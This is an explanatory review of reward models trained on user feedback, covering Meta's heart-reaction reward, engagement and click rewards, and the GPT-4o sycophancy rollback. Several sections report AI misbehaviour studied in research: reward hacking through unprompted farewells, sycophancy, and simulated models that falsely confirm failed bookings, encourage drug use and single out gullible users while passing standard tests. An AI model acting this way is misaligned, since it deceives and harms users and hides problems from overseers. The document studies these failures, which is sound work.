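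*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Reward variance is the spread of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's likely replies to one prompt. If this variance is small, training is slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair of replies correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. A less accurate reward model that separates the replies more widely can therefore improve the policy faster. The proofs simplify how training works, but experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters agreed with them.

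Low variance would explain why a policy fails to improve, but not why Falcon got worse. Its toxicity score rose by more than 70 per cent, so the reward must have changed its behaviour. One possible reason is that a chat prompt has no subreddit or posting time. If this version also trained on chat prompts, which the paper doesn't make clear, the reward model had to score replies with these details missing or made up. Scott and Roberts could test for a shortcut by changing the subreddit attached to a comment and measuring how much the reward changes.

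Other studies have also found a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings of policies trained on those models with PPO. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others.

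*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models did well on its benchmark but trained worse policies with PPO. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy, or had learned from prompts unlike those in the policy's training. Both were true when KARMA's reward model, a Llama trained on Reddit, scored Falcon's and Pythia's replies to UltraChat prompts. But being from the same family as the reward model didn't seem to help Llama 8B, which gained least on several tests. Scott and Roberts suspect that the similarity made reward hacking easier.

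It can still make sense to tell a reward model which community voted. For ComPO, Kumar and colleagues added subreddit names to comparisons between two comments from the same thread, so the name alone couldn't identify the winner. They also gave the name to the policy and judged its replies by that community's taste. In contrast, KARMA's reward model labelled single comments, and the tests of its policies had nothing to do with any subreddit.

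A developer could make use of posting time by training a reward model to learn one score for the reply and another for the advantage of posting early, much as X's notes model separates a note's helpfulness from a rater's leniency. The developer would then train the policy on the reply's score alone. KARMA's model couldn't separate the two because it combined everything into one probability.

Comparing replies within a thread still leaves shortcuts a reward model can learn, such as length or a confident tone. To counter these, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewords replies during training without changing their meaning and checks whether the reward model's preference shifts or reverses. Pairs with large shifts count for less in the Bradley–Terry loss. This could stop a reward model trained on votes from relying on superficial style, but it wouldn't help if voters preferred a false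 answer because they believed it.

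## Meta's reward model for heart reactions

KARMA's reward model learned from forum comments but scored machine-written replies. A company with a popular chatbot can avoid this mismatch by training on reactions to the chatbot's own replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta did this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to choose a heart emoji. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts, combined it with two reward models trained on guided annotation, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users.

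### Why hearts

Meta AI users can also give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, the reactions that OpenAI collects in ChatGPT. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They measured this satisfaction by retention, defined as still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after the first day. They tested how well the share of first-day replies with each reaction predicted retention, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts the person sent that day.

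| Reaction on the first day | Odds ratio for retention, per 10-point increase in the share of replies |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30 per cent of users return, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying them by 1.08 gives 0.46, or a probability of 31.6 per cent. A 10-point increase is also a big change, since someone who sent ten prompts would have to give one more heart to reach it. Thumbs-down predicted retention about as strongly as hearts did, but in the opposite direction (1/0.93 is about 1.08).

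These are only correlations. A person who already enjoys talking to chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the replies are like. Controlling for the number of prompts removes some of this difference, but probably not all of it. To find out whether replies that earn more hearts also bring people back, Meta would have to change the replies and count who returned. It did change the replies in a live test, but Han and colleagues report only the rate of heart reactions from it, not retention.

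### Learning from rare reactions

About 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's replies get a heart. The researchers raised that proportion to 10 per cent in their training set of a million examples, so 100,000 had hearts. Collecting that many at the natural rate takes about 100 million replies, so few companies could copy this method.

Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, estimated the probability of a heart.

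Without the resampling, a model could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by always predicting no heart. But resampling inflates the predictions, because it multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111. A reply with a true chance of 0.1 per cent gets a prediction of about 10 per cent, and one with a true chance of 0.2 per cent gets about 18 per cent. The order of the replies stays the same, so the predictions can still be used to choose between them.

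The zeros are a bigger problem, because a missing heart isn't a dislike. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 replies please the user and one of them gets a heart. Of the 999 replies labelled 0, 599 also pleased the user. More data could overcome this label noise if every pleasing reply had the same chance of a heart, but the chance depends on the conversation. Hearts were concentrated in chats where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and users often gave one as they finished a conversation. A correct answer to a tax question might be very useful and still almost never get a heart.

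People also rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model penalised some refusals that were appropriate. The researchers used a small safety classifier to try to filter out the examples that caused this, but it barely helped. They left the training data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias.

Heart data also contains no comparisons, since each prompt has only one reply for the user to react to. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on Anthropic's annotated helpfulness pairs. They kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A model trained on these single labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap narrowed as the training data grew.

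This is an easier test than learning from hearts, because each label still came from an annotator who had read both responses, and about half of the labels were positive. A Meta AI user has seen only one reply, and almost all of the labels are zeros, which are ambiguous because a user might not leave a heart for many reasons.

### Combining hearts with annotated rewards

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Han and colleagues trained it further with three reward models: the heart model, a helpfulness model and a safety model. The helpfulness model was trained on annotated pairs much like those used for Llama 3's main reward model, and the safety model on annotators' judgements of harmful replies.

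The heart reward model scored replies to prompts from real Meta AI users, while the safety reward model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies, the matching reward model scored them, and training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The researchers trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Hearts therefore made up about 9 per cent of the total weight in the moderate version and 23 per cent in the aggressive one.

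Hearts therefore gave Meta evidence of what ordinary users enjoy, which the annotated data lacked, but they didn't save any annotation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a later production system with a similar arrangement. Its main reward comes from a preference model, and models that predict user behaviour play a supporting role. Its developers chose this because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas they could closely control the quality of preference data.

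### Predicting the live heart rate

Before using the heart model for training, Han and colleagues checked whether it could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. They took ten candidate models that Meta had already tested on users, none of them trained to earn hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each model's average predicted heart score with the change in the rate of heart reactions in Meta's live test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be a strong correlation.

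The heart model was less accurate on single replies. On later conversations its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for KARMA's reward model. Many reward models learn to use length as a shortcut, but the heart model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10).

A developer could use such a model only for testing, to spot an unpopular update before any user sees it. Han and colleagues recommend this, but only together with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the heart score mainly measures how positive a reply sounds. They also warn that the method doesn't suit every signal. Retention, for example, is hard to predict because it depends on much more than any single reply.

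The 0.95 correlation may not hold for a policy trained to raise the predicted score, because of reward hacking. In the moderate version, the average predicted score rose by 18 per cent and the live rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent. In the aggressive version, they rose by 33 and 28 per cent. Both predictions were too high, though within the margin of error.

### What users got

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

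| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain was from a very low starting rate. The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000, or one extra heart for every 3,600 replies.

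The 95 per cent interval for this gain runs from about 19 to 37 per cent. For the moderate version it runs from 0.7 to 19 per cent, so the gain is only just statistically significant. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised users, not prompts, and one enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts. If the calculation allowed for this, the moderate version's gain might no longer be significant.

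Helpfulness fell in both versions, and safety violations on the adversarial prompts rose by more than a tenth. These results contradict the statement in Han and colleagues' introduction that the gains came while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The penalty on refusals may have contributed, since both versions made slightly fewer unnecessary refusals than the baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, Han and colleagues acknowledge these trade-offs and say that some loss seems unavoidable when the three rewards compete for the same amount of training.

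The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for the moderate version. By this rough measure, the loss was noticeable but not dramatic. The scores come from the helpfulness reward model, and the researchers don't report asking people to compare the versions.

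Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had also given the most hearts before the experiment. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by 2 per cent or less. The researchers found that the heart model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Users who wanted company seem to have got a warmer chatbot, but there is little sign that those who asked for facts benefited.

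### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The policy also learned to say goodbye too often. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The share of replies with that word nearly tripled in the moderate version and roughly quadrupled in the aggressive one. Both versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In the worst case, the aggressive version responded to a user's gibberish with repeated farewells.

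Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But in one appendix example comparing the moderate version with the baseline, a user greets the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply says that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The researchers note that this feels like reward hacking. A weight of 0.1 seems to have made the problem rarer without removing it.

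Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. In the aggressive version, an additional 2 per cent or so of replies contained "bye". If each of these was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2 per cent, but the actual gain was 28 per cent. The friendlier tone probably accounts for much of the rest.

The farewells are still a useful example of how an engagement signal can fail. Meta chose hearts partly because people who give them are more likely to return, but a chatbot that keeps ending the conversation may give them less reason to come back. A heart at the end of a good conversation probably expresses thanks for the whole conversation, but in training the reward model it counted toward the last reply, which was often a goodbye.

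The training method made this mistake easier to exploit. On the prompts for the heart reward, the heart model alone selected among the four replies, so nothing in that step checked whether a goodbye made sense. Han and colleagues suggest giving the heart reward only to replies that already score well on helpfulness, which should allow a farewell when the user is leaving and block one in reply to a greeting. They didn't test this, and instead controlled the problem by trying several weights for the heart reward and choosing a low one.

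### Rewarding longer conversations

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had earlier trained reward models on what users did after a reply. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), GPT-J 6B, a small open model with extra training on fiction, wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to show. The chatbot itself didn't change. The researchers compared three rewards over 30 days, each with its own group of new users, against a chatbot without a reward model.

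| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, and the gap is well beyond the margins of error of about 4.5 points. People may keep talking for reasons that don't make them want to come back, such as trying to get a sensible answer. Asking for a different reply is a clearer sign that something was wrong with the first one.

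Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating of four stars 84 per cent of the time, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A model that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones. All of these results are about engagement, and Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether users benefited from spending more time with the app.

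### Clicks and likes on search answers

Baidu's search engine shows answers written by a language model above its ordinary results. In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people saw, clicked, liked and disliked about 100,000 of these answers. In their simpler method, which resembles Meta's, a classifier predicts the reactions to an answer, and the reward is likes minus dislikes, divided by views plus clicks. Dividing by views corrects for exposure, which developers usually can't do with public votes.

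Their main method trains two models against each other. The first receives a question and a description of the reaction its answer should get, and writes an answer to match. The second tries to distinguish real combinations of question, answer and reaction from the first model's attempts. After training, Baidu can ask the first model for an answer that gets the best reaction.

Baidu's annotators rated this method about as highly as training on annotated preferences. When the researchers applied it after annotation-based training, the combination won 19 per cent of comparisons with annotation-based training alone, lost 6 per cent and tied the rest. GPT-4's evaluations showed no significant improvement from the behaviour data. The simpler classifier did worse, lowering annotators' satisfaction scores whether or not the model had already trained on annotated preferences. This suggests that a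 classifier like Meta's will not always work, though Meta had far more data and trained on two annotated rewards at the same time.

### Finding the careful users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. This gives a developer real preference pairs, but some people click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify these people without checking any individual label. The two replies come from different models, one of them known to be stronger. If careful people choose the stronger model's reply with probability $\mu$, then a particular user chooses it with probability

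$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. With $\mu$ at 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80 per cent of the time, a careless one 50 per cent, and someone with an attentiveness of 0.5 picks it 65 per cent of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices, and the developer discards the labels of those who seem careless.

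In most tests, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model standing in for a careful person. Keeping only the most attentive 80 per cent of users raised the DPO-trained model's win rate over its starting model by 1 to 6 points. Filtering didn't help when both replies came from the same model, because careful users also split evenly between the two.

Real users would be harder to sort. Someone who reads closely but prefers the weaker model's short answers would look careless, and the developer would discard a real preference that a minority of users hold. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when they ask about different things, but this would help only if the users in each group also had similar tastes.

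### Learning from the next message

Users who never press a feedback button may still write "that's wrong, try again". For *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT and found feedback of this kind in about 13 per cent of them. When a user was dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply. The new reply became the preferred response and the original the rejected one, which produced 20,281 preference pairs. Models trained on such pairs did better on standard benchmarks and when GPT-4 judged them against users' stated wishes. But the users never saw the new replies, so only the rejected reply in each pair reflects a real person's reaction.

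In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of conversations but trained a reward model directly on the users' reactions. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. Feedback was therefore much more common than in Meta's data. The researchers had a language model sort the messages by how satisfied the user seemed, counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive, and discarded the neutral messages. This left 186,000 replies labelled on a four-level scale.

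The reward model estimates the chance that a reply is above each of the first three levels. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these chances, so chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. Training on levels preserves the difference between an angry rejection and a minor correction, which is lost with a yes-or-no label.

The 8-billion-parameter version matched Arena users' preferences 62.5 per cent of the time and scored 86.0 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues got almost the same results with a model of similar size trained on Stack Exchange votes. Several reward models trained on ordinary preference pairs scored above 90 on RewardBench, but WildReward had the best score of any model tested on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often the more polished one. The researchers point out that users complain about long, confident answers that turn out to be wrong.

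The reward model also worked for training a policy. When Peng and colleagues used it to choose new preference pairs during DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's score on Arena-Hard, a test judged by a language model, rose from 55.7 to 63.5. With ArmoRM as the reward model, the score rose to 57.7. In a separate test, reward models did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Labels from a varied crowd may therefore be more useful than the same number from a few very active people, who dominate many vote datasets.

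Peng and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no classifier like Meta's can't rank replies well enough to serve as a reward model by itself. But Meta's experiment with single labels suggests that the loss can be small. What the labels mean may matter more than how many levels they have, since a missing heart, unlike a complaint, is hardly evidence against a reply.

Refusals were a problem for WildReward too, because people complain when a chatbot turns down a harmful request. A language model found about 572 complaints about proper refusals, or 0.3 per cent of the data, and the researchers corrected their labels. The correction raised how often the 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. Meta's attempt to filter out such examples had achieved almost nothing, perhaps because removing them doesn't teach a model that a good refusal deserves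 a high score. On harmless requests, however, the correction reduced how often WildReward preferred a helpful answer to a refusal from 97 to 72 per cent.

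## The GPT-4o rollback and experiments on training for approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It withdrew the model within days because it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

### The update

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

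OpenAI says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The same update changed how the model used newer data and memory, the information that ChatGPT keeps about a user. Neither statement gives the weight of the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't compare it with the weights that Meta tried for hearts.

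### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the new model generally did well on them. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Staff also talked to the model, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

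OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The new model did well, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

OpenAI's A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it judged the models by thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people will also do well in a test that counts them. Meta's live test of hearts, by contrast, came with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

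Hill and Valentino-DeVries later investigated the episode for the New York Times. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, Slashdot's summary of their article. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

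In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. If it measures satisfaction by return visits, as Meta did when choosing hearts, a sycophantic model could still score well. *Ceri sfaturi inteligenței artificiale?*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax, describes an experiment published in *Science* in which more than 2,400 people talked to either neutral or sycophantic chatbots. Participants preferred and trusted the sycophantic ones and were more willing to return to them for personal advice. They also became more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise.

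OpenAI's other promises address the failure more directly. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users a chance to test models before release, and announce even small updates.

### How much did the thumbs data do?

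OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes had looked beneficial separately but that they may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report in either statement that it had trained a version of the update without the thumbs reward, which would have been the obvious way to check that reward's effect.

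*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, says that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs reactions. This combines the "short-term feedback" of OpenAI's first statement with the thumbs reward of its second. It's a fair guess at what OpenAI meant, but it leaves out the other changes.

Some of the trouble began before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first signs came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of these people were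 hospitalised and three died. An update that was live for less than a week seems unlikely to explain most of these cases.

Approval data could still have been at fault, because OpenAI was probably already using other kinds of it. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, much as training on heart reactions at Meta mainly changed the chatbot's tone.

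Memory may also have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how often 14 models agreed with users when they should have corrected them or added a caveat. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 28 to 46 per cent, without any training, when the researchers put a paragraph about the user just before the question. The profiles were invented and matched the questions closely, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, but it's large enough that the sycophancy shouldn't be attributed to the thumbs reward alone.

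### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had seen worse behaviour in a simulation the year before, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, the method for single responses marked good or bad, then started another round with the updated model.

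| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem, such as a drug habit | Support for what they wanted to do | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Replies after a harmful choice that they had enjoyed | Leave out the risks |
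| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the booking example, the user can't see that the tool has failed, so even a sensible person who doesn't care about flattery might give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data has the same weakness whenever people rate advice before they find out whether it was good.

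Not every real user would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the personal-problem conversations with such users making up only a minority, down to 2 per cent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that minority and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from background details in the conversation, such as signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the researchers didn't tell the model that these users were gullible.

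A model can get more approval by singling people out. Suppose that 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and the other two only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and encouraging everyone gets two. A model that can tell the groups apart can give each the response it prefers and get all 100. In an A/B test, this manipulative model would look slightly better than the honest one because the two users it harmed would also have given it a thumbs-up.

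### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF to the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned instead to ask whether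 the user really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

Filtering failed in the booking and harmful-choice conversations because the filter missed much of the bad behaviour. In the political and personal-problem conversations, it caught most of the bad behaviour, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline cases that remained.

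Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training on user feedback. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies, the scores were the same as before training. This weakens OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy, because a general test can miss behaviour that appears only with certain users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

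The experiment doesn't show how many real people reward manipulation, since the researchers chose what the simulated users would like. They admit that the harmful-choice set-up is unrealistic. In the main runs, user feedback was the only reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined it with other rewards. The result is better read as a warning about what can happen if even a few users reward manipulation, and a product with hundreds of millions of users very likely has some who do.

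Guided annotation is less vulnerable to this kind of targeting. Paid annotators can be fooled too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. However, annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, may reveal something about themselves in the conversation.

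### Training for a simulated audience

A social media post has to please many readers at once, so the model can't adapt it to each one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou tested whether training for popularity would still make posts less truthful. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of posts about news articles, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers who chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained each model to predict the readers' comments.

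The headline result, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement and a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from one Qwen model. It won 57.5 per cent of its contests against the original version, where an even match would be 50, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. GPT-4o identified the disinformation by comparing each post with its article. The definition was strict enough to include a post that reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article said at least 78.

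The full results are much more mixed. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by characteristics such as age, education and income, instead of by short biographies. The table shows how far the win rate was above 50 per cent, in percentage points, and the relative change in disinformation.

| Model | Trained on | Win rate, biographies | Disinformation, biographies | Win rate, demographics | Disinformation, demographics |
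|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Preferred posts | +5.4 | +139% | +2.4 | −12% |
| Qwen | Posts and comments | +7.5 | +189% | +5.7 | +77% |
| Llama | Preferred posts | +2.8 | −15% | +5.1 | −25% |
| Llama | Posts and comments | +2.4 | −29% | +5.8 | −3% |

All eight trained models became more popular, but only three produced more disinformation. Llama became both more popular and more accurate. Training for an audience can make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always. The evidence on style is more consistent, since populist language increased in all eight models when they wrote election messages instead.

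Simulated readers may also be easier to mislead than real ones. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a made-up claim. When they tested sales pitches on real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. This shows that the simulation predicted which pitch people would find persuasive, but it doesn't show how real readers would respond to false news. High engagement also doesn't mean people wanted what they saw, as the audit of Twitter's ranking showed.

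### Agreement in real preference data

Simulations do not settle whether real people's choices reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined this in three existing datasets. They used a language model to identify the claims in each user's message, judge whether the claims were valid, and rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

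| Dataset | Who chose | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful reply | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of different values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable response, but often because the user was right. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gap shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is also a reasonable dislike of being corrected when right. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were 4.1 points less likely to contain an unjustified correction.

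The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the dataset most like product feedback. In these cases, a user might give a one-sided account of a quarrel and want support. But when a user with an invalid claim seemed open to criticism, the same voters slightly preferred the more challenging response (−3.5 points), so what people reward depends on what they want from the conversation.

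A small gap in the data can still have a large effect on a trained model. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the only one with inappropriate agreement in 8.8 per cent of pairs, and the rejected response was the only one in 6.4 per cent. Where the two differed, the sycophantic response therefore won 58 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned only this preference would score the sycophantic response higher by

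$$\log\frac{8.8}{6.4} \approx 0.32$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective would multiply the odds of that response by $e^{0.32/0.1}$, or about 24. If the two responses were equally likely before training, the sycophantic one would appear 96 per cent of the time afterwards. Real reward models learn many other preferences that can outweigh this one, and training rarely reaches the theoretical optimum. But a weak preference in the labels can still have a strong effect on the model, so it matters if a new reward weakens the influence of one that was limiting sycophancy.

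Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels, and none of the datasets contains thumbs reactions from a product. Their main grader and two others agreed only moderately about which responses were inappropriate, although all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset. The study also can't show that better instructions explain the low figure for Community Alignment, because that dataset had different prompts and annotators. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, preferred responses to invalid factual claims were more agreeable by 10.1 points, but this figure comes from only 375 pairs.

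### Is approval itself the problem?

Developers can introduce sycophancy through written guidelines as well as through thumbs data from users. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then used them to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views. Models trained with instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained with instructions that favoured the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

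Who judges a reply seems to matter more than whether the data records approval. A person who presses thumbs-up may be judging a reply about their own behaviour, which a forum voter rarely is. In the study described by Mediafax, researchers gave 11 chatbots Reddit stories in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The chatbots sided with the poster in more than half of the cases. On this kind of question, bystanders' votes could make a model less sycophantic, although they bring the other biases described earlier.

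Thumbs data is a poor source for teaching a model when to disagree, because the person giving the thumbs-up is the one the model is trained to please, and usually gives it before finding out whether the advice was good. Developers can lower the weight of a thumbs reward, combine it with other rewards or filter out the worst examples, but these steps don't remove the problem. The data can still be useful for finding replies that annoyed people or failed to answer them.

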